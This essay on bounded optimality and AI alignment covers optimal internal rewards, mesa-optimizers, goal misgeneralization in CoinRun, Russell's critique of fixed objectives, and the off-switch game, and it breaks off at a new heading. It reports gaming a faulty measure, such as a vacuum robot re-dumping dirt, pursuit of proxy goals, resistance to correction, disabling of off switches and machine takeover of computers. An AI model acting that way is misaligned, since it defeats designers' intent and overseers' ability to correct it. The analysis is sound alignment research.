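Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), treated the choice of an internal reward as an optimization problem. Their agent A is a fixed learning algorithm that accepts any reward function r from a set R_A. Running A with reward r in some environment produces a history h, and a separate function F scores that history for the designer. They call F "fitness", because evolution plays the designer's part for animals. The optimal reward is

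r* = argmax (average F(h) when A uses r), over all r in R_A

The average covers the designer's whole distribution of environments. The designer searches for the r that leads to the most F, and for each candidate r, the agent searches during its lifetime for behaviour that collects a lot of r. Since R_A includes the reward that copies F, the optimal reward can never do worse than that copy.

In the 1995 paper's terms, the internal reward is part of the program l. Solving the optimal reward problem means finding the best program in a small subset of L_M whose members differ only in their reward. The best program in all of L_M scores at least as high as the best program in that subset.

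In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box can hold food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. F is the number of meals the agent eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was opening, and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. The smaller penalty gave the agent a reason to open boxes before they held food, so it learned where they were and how to reach them, and could start eating as soon as food appeared. It ate more over its lifetime than an agent with the best reward that depended only on eating.

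### Why a limited planner can need another goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a different goal helps because it makes up for the agent's limits. Their first experiment uses a three-by-three grid in which walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer's objective is the average number of worms eaten per step. The agent can always see the worm, but it plans only d steps ahead, and some positions require a plan of eight steps.

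If no plan of d steps reaches the worm, every action scores zero on the designer's objective and the agent picks one at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second term to the internal reward, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The term is zero for an action the agent has just taken in that state, and close to 1 for one it has not taken there for a long time. They searched for the best weights on the two terms at each planning depth d from 0 to 9.

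The extra term helped a great deal at intermediate planning depths. In some cases an agent that had it did at least as well as one that planned two steps further using the designer's objective alone. The term gave no advantage at either end of the range. At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so no reward can affect its actions. At depth 8 or more it can always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's objective already leads to the best behaviour.

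A smaller, made-up example shows the same pattern. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0, the food is in cell 4, and the designer wants the agent to reach the food in as few steps as possible. The agent can move left or right, and moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. Reaching the food gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

An agent that looks one step ahead detects the food only from cell 3. Until then its two actions tie, so it moves at random. Getting n cells along this corridor by random moves takes n(n + 1) steps on average. The agent therefore needs 12 steps to reach cell 3 and one more to reach the food, or 13 in all. Now add a bonus of 0.1 for entering a cell that the agent has not yet visited in this episode. Moving right always earns the bonus and moving left never does, so the agent reaches the food in four steps. The same calculation works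 for other depths, if food counts for slightly less the later it comes:

| Steps of look-ahead | Average steps to food, no bonus | Average steps to food, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

To use the bonus, the machine needs memory to record which cells the agent has visited, but this may take fewer resources than planning three steps further.

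Short plans are only one kind of limit. In three other experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent unlimited look-ahead but a poor picture of its world. In the first, it cannot see the worm until it reaches the worm's cell, and it keeps no record of where it has looked. In the second, its sensor cannot distinguish two neighbouring cells in a dark room. In the third, a fan blows away from the worm, and the agent's model ignores the fact that the wind depends on where the worm is. The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

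| Experiment | Random actions | Designer's objective | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two rows, the reference agent takes the best route around the trouble spot. With the hidden worm, an agent that pursues the designer's objective does far worse than one that acts at random. In the dark room, an agent with that objective keeps going in and coming out on the same side, because its model includes some chance of coming out on the other side. The best internal reward in the dark room penalizes places where the model has recently made bad predictions, so the agent takes the long way round. The same reward worked well in the wind experiment, with 78.2 worms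 per 1,000 steps, which suggests that it was not just tuned to one map.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's. The best internal reward depends on the limits it makes up for, so a designer who moves a program to a faster machine may have to change its reward as well. Finding that reward also takes computation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) proposed a method that adjusts the reward step by step, using the agent's experience during its lifetime.

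### Equal scores, different goals

In the five-cell corridor, three programs reach the food in four steps: the one-step agent with the bonus, an agent that plans four steps ahead and has a reward only for food, and a program that always moves right. All three are bounded-optimal if the machine can run them, since no program can reach the food faster. Suppose instead that the agent starts in cell 2 and the food is in cell 0. The planner goes left, the program that always moves right ends up pushing against the right-hand wall forever, and the one-step agent is equally likely to go either way at first. The designer could not have predicted these differences from the score, because it covered only corridors with food at the right-hand end.

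Here the designer at least knows what each program's goal is, having written it. Machine learning usually searches for whole programs, and any goal a program acquires is a by-product of the search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a vocabulary for this situation. The training process is the "base optimizer", and the score it uses to select programs is the "base objective". The selected program may itself search through possible actions or plans for those that do best by some criterion. If so, it is a "mesa-optimizer", and its criterion is the "mesa-objective". Write θ for the program's parameters and π_θ for its behaviour. Then

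θ* = argmax (expected O_base of π_θ), over all θ

π_θ = argmax (expected O_mesa of π, given θ), over all π

This has the same nested form as the optimal reward problem, except that nobody chooses the inner objective directly. Training evaluates π_θ, so O_mesa affects that evaluation only through π_θ.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and they lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective rewards light from the lamp. A program that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but a process that selects programs only by their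 behaviour cannot use that evidence to distinguish the two programs.

Limited computation can also make a program more likely to pursue a goal that differs from the designer's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury now slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply avoids pain doesn't need this calculation. A program with little time per decision benefits from similar shortcuts, so Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". The penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but those that do are more likely to pursue a proxy (a stand-in for the base objective).

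The experiments with worms support this argument, since agents with a different goal did better than agents with the designer's. A search for the bounded-optimal program may therefore select a program with another goal because it does better, not just to break a tie. Sorg and colleagues present this as good news for designers, which it is in the environments they tested.

### An agent that ran past the coin

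Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) then reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. One demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels.

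When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 percent. This small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

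The agent might have learned to seek the wall behind the coin instead of to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's movements therefore suggested that its goal was to move right, while its value estimates suggested that its goal was to reach the wall, and neither goal was to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agent's "goal" describes its behaviour, and the network may contain no single objective that corresponds to it.

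More recent work tries to predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents went through two stages of training, each with its own target. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of held-back pairs.

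Shape usually mattered more than colour in these choices, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Their agents are tiny, and the same may not hold for larger systems, but if it does, two programs with the same training score can have different goals because they learned their tasks in a different order. The value V(l, M, **E**) does not reflect that difference unless **E** contains an environment where the difference affects behaviour.

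### Would a broader range of environments help?

A defender of bounded optimality can reply that the designers in these examples described the wrong environments. If **E** and its probabilities match the conditions in which the system will work, the bounded-optimal program has the highest expected score there, whatever its internal goal. This is correct, so the CoinRun result does not contradict the definition. But the reply is useful only if designers can make **E** broad enough to cover those conditions.

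Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues needed more variety, because the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the target could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

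Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much variety in training levels is enough to prevent an agent from learning a proxy goal. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which an agent that pursues the proxy can lose a substantial part of its true score. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy. The loss can be large in use, where such levels may be common.

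On a limited machine, the problem can remain even when a program is exactly bounded-optimal (ε = 0) and α is above zero. Suppose one program always heads for the usual place, and scores 0.90 on ordinary levels and 0 on unusual ones. Another checks where the target is, which takes time, and scores 0.88 on both. The first program has the higher average whenever unusual levels make up less than about 2.2 percent of training. If they make up 90 percent of the levels in use, the first program averages 0.09 and the second still averages 0.88. So the designer has to include unusual levels in training and give them enough weight.

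Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different criterion, minimax expected regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there. During training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the target has high regret wherever the target is in an unusual place, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This is because a policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has at most ε regret on any level.

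That proof assumes that any policy is available, including ones that no program on M could produce. If the best program on M has a worst-case regret of ρ, the same reasoning guarantees only a score within ρ + ε of the best possible. The criterion also uses the worst case instead of the designer's probabilities, so the resulting program may not be bounded-optimal in the 1995 sense. And it requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that mistakes may occur. In their experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

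Designers could also try to detect a wrong goal by watching the finished program. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how precisely behavioural data alone can predict an agent's actions in new environments, assuming the agent acts on a model of the world. A designer who needs a more precise prediction than those bounds allow must examine the program itself or make further assumptions about how it works.

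## Why did Russell turn against fixed objectives, and did he give up bounded optimality?

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, called it a mistake to build machines that optimize fixed objectives. Bounded optimality, as he and Subramanian defined it in 1995, scores every program by a fixed objective. He was still recommending it as a definition of intelligence in 2016, and a year later he counted it among the early work he was "most proud of". His concern about objectives developed slowly and drew on warnings that others had given decades earlier.

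### The bottle factory and the vacuum cleaner

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people will always control a machine because nothing comes out of it that they didn't put in. His counterexample was a kind of checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

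Wiener then considered what happens when a machine has the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points if the rules for victory don't match what the country wants. He concluded that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ...".

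He limited this advice to cases where people can't interfere with a machine after starting it, because it acts too fast and they can't undo what it does. In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview Edge published in 2017, Russell paraphrases the passage but leaves out this condition. The condition matters because an owner who counts the bottles every week can give the factory the wrong purpose and lose only about a week's production.

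Wiener also discussed limited computation in his essay. He rejected perfect play as a model for games like checkers because no player can allow for the best reply to every best reply. Russell and Subramanian started from much the same complaint 35 years later. Wiener applied it to the people in charge as well. Their slowness is part of the danger, because they may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished.

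Russell and Norvig argued in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their 1995 textbook that the measure of success has to come from outside the agent, "imposed by some authority", because an agent that rates its own performance may delude itself. People do this when they fail to get something and then say they never really wanted it.

The authority can also choose the wrong objective. In a well-known example from later editions of their textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose performance measure is the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximize this by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

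The incentive can be strong. Suppose the floor starts with 10 units of dirt, the robot picks up one unit a minute, and emptying its bag onto the floor takes a minute. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 10. A robot that dumps its full bag 43 times scores 437 and leaves three units on the floor at the end of the shift. If only a person can open the bag, the best possible score is 10 and the floor ends up clean, so the faulty measure does no harm until somebody builds a robot that can empty its own bag.

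The textbook's remedy is a better measure, such as one point for each clean square at each moment. Russell and Norvig generally advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. They admit that this leaves hard choices, since a robot that does a mediocre job all day can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works hard and takes long breaks. Russell later gave up the assumption behind this advice, which was that a careful designer can find the right measure and write it down.

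### What Russell had not understood in 1994

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says he was a fairly straightforward techno-optimist in his youth. He thought maximizing expected utility was in some sense the right definition of intelligence, but no real machine could meet it, so he looked for one that would necessarily have a solution.

Russell credits his reading of philosophy for how he arrived at bounded optimality. When philosophers run into a paradox, they ask which assumption led to it and then redefine the problem. Russell's paradox was what a system should do when it can't calculate what it should do. He decided that this question has no answer, because "rational action" makes no sense for a limited system. He therefore turned from choosing actions to choosing programs, but did not yet question where the objective came from.

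In 1994, Russell was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded. By his account, the benefits looked enormous and the obvious drawbacks were mass unemployment and loss of control, but "I didn't have a good understanding of why exactly we would fail". He asks people to imagine being a gorilla and wondering whether their ancestors should have produced humans. He points out that the analogy is inexact because gorillas did not consciously design humans. People do design their machines and choose the objective, and this difference points towards his later answer.

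By the time of the interview he had that answer. He says the risk comes from extremely competent machines whose objectives have solutions that people turn out not to like, and he dismisses the film plot in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He repeats an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a sufficiently intelligent machine that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would turn the whole planet into a machine for calculating them.

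This case can still arise under bounded optimality. The 1995 definition fixes the machine M, and the planet-sized computer is a different machine, but other computers can be part of M's environment. If U counts the digits that exist anywhere in the world, the bounded-optimal program for M may take over those computers.

Russell talks about bounded optimality and about badly chosen objectives in the same interview, some way apart, and does not connect them.

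### From inferring rewards to rejecting fixed objectives

Part of Russell's later proposal began with the question of whether reinforcement learning was a good model of how animals and people learn. In 1998 he published a short paper that posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to work out from observed behaviour what reward, if any, that behaviour maximizes. The paper treated an objective as something unknown that one could infer from evidence, but he had not yet proposed this as a way to keep machines under control.

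In 2016 Russell published both old and new lines of work. One publication updated his 1997 paper on rationality and intelligence. Its abstract describes a series of conceptual shifts from rational agency to bounded optimality, which Russell presents as closer to our informal idea of intelligence and as a way to narrow the gap between theory and practice. The abstract does not mention wrong objectives. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, he also introduced what he now calls assistance games, in which a machine has to serve a person's preferences without knowing them at the start.

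Russell presented the new work to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell and Norvig then revised their textbook for its fourth edition (dated April 2020 by the publisher, with a 2021 copyright). In the preface they drop the assumption that the objective is fixed and known, and the chapter on simple decisions has a section on unknown preferences.

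In their opening chapter, Russell and Norvig call the usual approach the "standard model" and make two changes to it. One, which they call a refinement, allows for agents with limited time to compute. The other is more fundamental and concerns the model's assumption that people will supply a fully specified objective. They write that this assumption probably makes the model wrong in the long run, and by 2022 Russell was making the same claim without "probably".

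### The argument against the standard model

Russell's critique has three premises:

1. In the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it.
2. Outside artificial tasks such as chess, people can't state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A more capable machine achieves the stated objective more effectively, including whatever is wrong with it.

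Russell concludes that the standard model becomes harder to defend as machines grow more capable and are used outside the laboratory, and that people may lose control of them altogether.

Russell traces researchers' practice of assuming a fixed objective back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. Control engineers and statisticians do the same when they minimize a given cost function or expected loss. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine is uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knows its objective perfectly.

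The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that nobody deliberately chose this model. Nearly all the algorithms researchers produce assume some specification of the goal because that is how people do AI research, not because researchers claim that people should write down an objective that captures their goals with certainty. The one exception he knew of was human-robot interaction, where researchers had long struggled with objectives that are hard to write down. His point supports Russell's description and explains why few people have been willing to defend the standard model itself against Russell's critique. The habit is also excusable, because uncertainty about the goal makes an algorithm more complicated and brings little benefit when the task is a board game with a built-in score.

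Russell uses examples to support his claim that people can't state their objectives. One example in the textbook is a self-driving car that has to reach its destination safely. All driving carries some risk, so a car that had to be strictly safe could never leave the garage. The designer has to decide how much risk to accept for how much progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passengers. Medical treatment is harder still, because patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that differ from case to case. These examples make it reasonable to expect that designers will leave something out, which is enough for Russell's argument, even though they don't prove that a complete objective is impossible.

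The premise about capability is weaker. It holds for the vacuum cleaner and for the motorway controller of Pan and colleagues, but it fails for the mail sorter, which made fewer of the wrongly scored errors as it improved. Russell writes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable", but the three premises alone do not support such a strong conclusion.

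He also claims that a capable machine with a fixed objective may take steps in advance to make sure it achieves that objective. If those steps include preventing people from changing or stopping it, Wiener's condition holds again, this time because of the machine's own actions. An error that people could otherwise have corrected then becomes permanent. Much of the case for abandoning fixed objectives depends on this claim that the machine may resist correction.

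Russell also argues that it isn't rational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives when there is a "significant possibility" that those objectives differ from their own. How large a possibility is significant depends on what is at stake. Suppose a machine brings a benefit of 1 if its objective is right and a loss of L if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is wrong. Compared with doing nothing, deploying the machine pays on average only if

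p < 1/(1 + L)

If L is 5, as it might be for a mail sorter, people can accept a probability of up to about 17 percent. If L is 9,999, the limit is one in 10,000. Russell's argument is therefore weak against a sorter with slightly wrong weights, and much stronger against a general-purpose system that could do large-scale damage.

Russell's diagnosis also leaves out agents that learn the wrong behavior from a correct reward. He writes that the harmful objectives will be ones that "we ourselves have inserted", yet the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun had been correctly rewarded for reaching it during training. A designer could follow Russell's advice about written objectives and still have this problem.

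### King Midas

Russell often explains the critique with the story of King Midas. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and a god grants the wish, so his food and drink turn to gold too. The wish is the written objective. His intended objective included being rich and many things he didn't think to mention, such as being able to eat. The god understands the wish and bears Midas no ill will, so incompetence doesn't explain the result.

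The story also shows how limiting a machine's power can prevent harm. If the gift had worked on only one object a day, Midas could have turned a table to gold and still eaten his dinner, becoming rich on the same badly worded wish. The harm comes from a wrong objective combined with enough power to carry it out everywhere.

In Ovid's version, Midas repents and the god lets him wash the gift away in a river. Russell similarly says that the third wish people ask of a genie is always to undo the first two. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, which Wiener retold, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He then wishes his son back, and has to use the last wish to send the ghost away. These people all still have some way to cancel the wish, but Russell fears that a sufficiently capable machine would leave people without one.

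### Has Russell withdrawn his endorsement?

Russell was already working on machines with uncertain objectives when he published the 2016 update, which clearly endorses bounded optimality. He endorses it again in the 2017 interview, where he looks back and calls the bounded-optimal program "the program that we should aim for", without correcting that view in light of the Midas problem.

The later evidence is weaker. In the third edition of the textbook, the closing chapter included a section called "Are We Going in the Right Direction?", which compared several standards of rationality and judged bounded optimality the most promising foundation for AI. Russell and Norvig's table of contents for the fourth edition lists two sections in the closing chapter, on AI components and AI architectures, and no longer includes the old heading. That might reflect a change of mind or just a reorganized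 book, since the opening chapter still says that the standard model needs to allow for limited computation.

*If We Succeed* does not mention bounded optimality. Russell discusses limited computation there mainly as a fact about people, because it leads them to make mistakes that obscure their preferences. He does not withdraw his earlier endorsement, or say whether or how the 1995 definition would apply once the objective is no longer fixed. Only a comparison of the arguments can show whether he could consistently hold both positions.

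### Does the critique refute bounded optimality?

There is a good case that Russell's rejection of fixed objectives conflicts with bounded optimality, which defines success by a given objective. *If We Succeed* ends by calling for AI itself to be redefined, away from optimizing a given objective and towards building machines that are provably beneficial to people. Russell can't keep that demand and also hold, without qualification, that the bounded-optimal program is the one to aim for, because for the vacuum cleaner with the faulty measure, that program dumps the dirt.

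Russell's criticism of machines that pursue a fixed objective still mostly applies to bounded-optimal programs, even though they need not pursue anything. Selecting a program by a faulty score causes the damage, even if the program itself has no goal. For example, a table of canned responses can contain the instruction to dump the dirt, and a designer who picks the table with the highest score will pick one that does.

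But the critique does not affect the theorems, since they hold for every U. It even relies on the kind of comparison that Russell and Subramanian made. To say that a more capable machine is more dangerous, Russell needs a measure of capability, and in the standard model that measure is how well the machine achieves a given objective. If he rejected the idea of success relative to an objective, he could no longer state his third premise. The critique therefore refutes only the claim that bounded optimality alone is the right aim for AI.

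### Are these two separate questions?

On another reading, the critique is compatible with bounded optimality, which defines what it means for a limited machine to do well on a score, because the critique concerns where the score comes from. Each problem can occur without the other. The god in the Midas story has unlimited power but a faulty wish to carry out, while a chess program that loses on time has the right objective but is too slow. The textbook's opening chapter supports this reading by treating limited rationality and misspecified objectives as separate amendments to the standard model. Russell makes a similar distinction when he writes that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions.

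The questions are distinct, but designers have to answer them together. As the example with r₄ showed, a faster machine can make a harmless error in the objective harmful. People also have limited time to think, so they can't consider every outcome in advance, which is one reason written objectives are incomplete. As Wiener saw, whether people can correct a mistake depends on how fast they think compared with the machine.

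### Does the critique change only the score?

The remaining possibility is that Russell's critique corrects one input to the definition. If U is the intended objective instead of the written one, the bounded-optimal program is the best that the machine can do for the people concerned. The definition does not require anyone to be able to write U down. This reading fits Russell's account of how his two models relate. He calls the standard model an "extreme special case" of the new one. It applies when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. The written and intended objectives then agree, and the 1995 definition works as it stands.

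This is the best of the three readings, provided it doesn't imply that the designer only has to write a better score. The textbook made that kind of repair when it changed the score from dirt collected to clean squares. Russell now argues that, for machines that act widely in the world, the next score will have gaps too. The assumption that the designer can supply U before the machine starts work is the input that has to change.

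Without that assumption, the definition loses much of its practical use. A rule might finish before the deadline and have a quality of either 0.9 or −1, depending on what people want. If the designer doesn't know which, they can't use Theorem 1 to choose between it and a rule with a known quality of 0.7. One of the two rules is better for the people concerned, but nobody can identify it by calculation alone. The designer could assign probabilities to the two cases and choose the rule with the higher average. With equal probabilities, the uncertain rule averages −0.05, so the designer would choose the known one and lose 0.2 whenever the uncertain rule was better. A machine that could find out what people wanted before acting might avoid that loss, but in all the 1995 examples the designer is assumed to have settled the score in advance.

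## What replaces the fixed objective, and can it be stated as bounded optimality?

A designer who is unsure what people want can choose a program by averaging over the possibilities, but this fixes the objective before the machine starts work. Russell proposes that the machine remain uncertain about what people want while it runs, so that it can learn from their behaviour. His three principles from *Human Compatible*, restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, are that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

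Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person ranks complete futures, including gambles between them. Preferences therefore have the same scope as U in the 1995 paper, which assigns a value to whole histories. He also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions and the things people have built.

The first principle does not mean that the machine should copy people's wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that this person wants coffee, but not start wanting coffee itself.

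### A game with one shared score

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a game between a person and a machine, now called an assistance game. A designer describes the game by specifying:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible values for θ, the preference parameter
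- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ
- the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. The person sees θ and the machine does not, although both know the probabilities. At each step they both see the state and act at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. Both are scored by the same reward. The machine chooses its actions using only the record of states and actions, so it cannot work out θ directly from the rewards.

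The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but both can increase it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a machine who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. First the person makes two items, in any combination. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

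A machine that ignores the person's choice can only use the average θ, which is 0.5. Its best option is then to make 50 of each item, worth 50. Suppose instead that the machine watches the person make whichever two items they like best. If they make two paperclips, θ must be above 0.5, and its average is now 0.75. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 67.5 on average. If they make two staples, it makes 90 staples, with the same expected value. Watching therefore raises the expected value of the machine's work from 50 to 67.5.

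Some people can do better by teaching the machine. For someone with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if they make two staples, the machine will then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If both players treat one of each as a sign of near indifference, the machine will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. This raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3, because few people are that close to indifferent.

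Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. Some simulated people gave an expert demonstration, going straight to the best place and staying there. Others chose a route that showed the machine several good places. On every measure they used, the machine did better after the second kind of demonstration.

### When does uncertainty change anything?

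According to a standard argument, uncertainty about the objective makes no difference. A machine that doesn't know which of several rewards is the right one can maximize their average, and it will behave exactly as if it were certain that the average was its reward. This would make Russell's second principle pointless.

Russell accepts the argument when nothing can resolve the uncertainty. In the office example, the machine moves last, so on its own turn it should act on the average θ. But a machine that fixed θ at 0.5 before the game began would have no reason to watch the person, and would miss the gain from 50 to 67.5. Averaging too early prevents the machine from acting differently on different evidence. Russell therefore sees the flow of information about preferences from people to machines at "run-time" as the main difference between the two models.

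Asking and waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason as watching. Asking gives the machine evidence it would not otherwise get, and waiting keeps options open until the evidence arrives. Russell also cites work showing that a machine in this position will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), concerns a machine that can let a person stop it. The machine has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine does not. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

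Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts the example that Russell uses in *Human Compatible*. Rob, a digital assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. There is a 60 percent chance that U is positive, in which case it averages 30, and a 40 percent chance that it is negative, in which case it averages −20. The three options are worth:

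- booking at once: 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10
- switching off: 0
- deferring to Alice: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Deferring is better because Alice blocks the booking in exactly the cases where it would harm her. The same reasoning works for any distribution of U. A person who decides correctly turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Whatever U turns out to be,

max(U, 0) ≥ U and max(U, 0) ≥ 0

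Averages preserve both inequalities, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

and therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Let G be the average benefit, counting harmful cases as zero, and let B be the average harm, counting beneficial cases as zero. Acting is worth G − B and deferring is worth G, so the gain from deferring over the better alternative is the smaller of G and B. For the hotel, G is 18 and B is 8, so the gain is 8. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, who thinks that U lies between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so.

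All of this requires Alice's decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 5, half the value of booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike and show that it never makes deferring better than both alternatives. They also show that a machine that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person might choose wrongly. A machine in the standard model is certain in this way because it takes its objective as given.

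The inequality holds whatever the reason for the machine's uncertainty about U. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a machine that knew Alice's preferences perfectly might still not know something she knows, such as that the hotel is closed for repairs. So a machine with a fixed, known objective can also have reason to defer, as long as the person is better informed. That reason weakens as the machine comes to know more about the world than the person does. Uncertainty about preferences may last longer, because the person is in a better position to know her own preferences.

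A designer could also make a machine accept an off switch without relying on uncertainty, by rewarding it for being switched off. But the machine may then have an incentive to be switched off when people would prefer it to keep working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Nate Soares and others had tried to adjust a utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

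### Mistakes and the cost of asking

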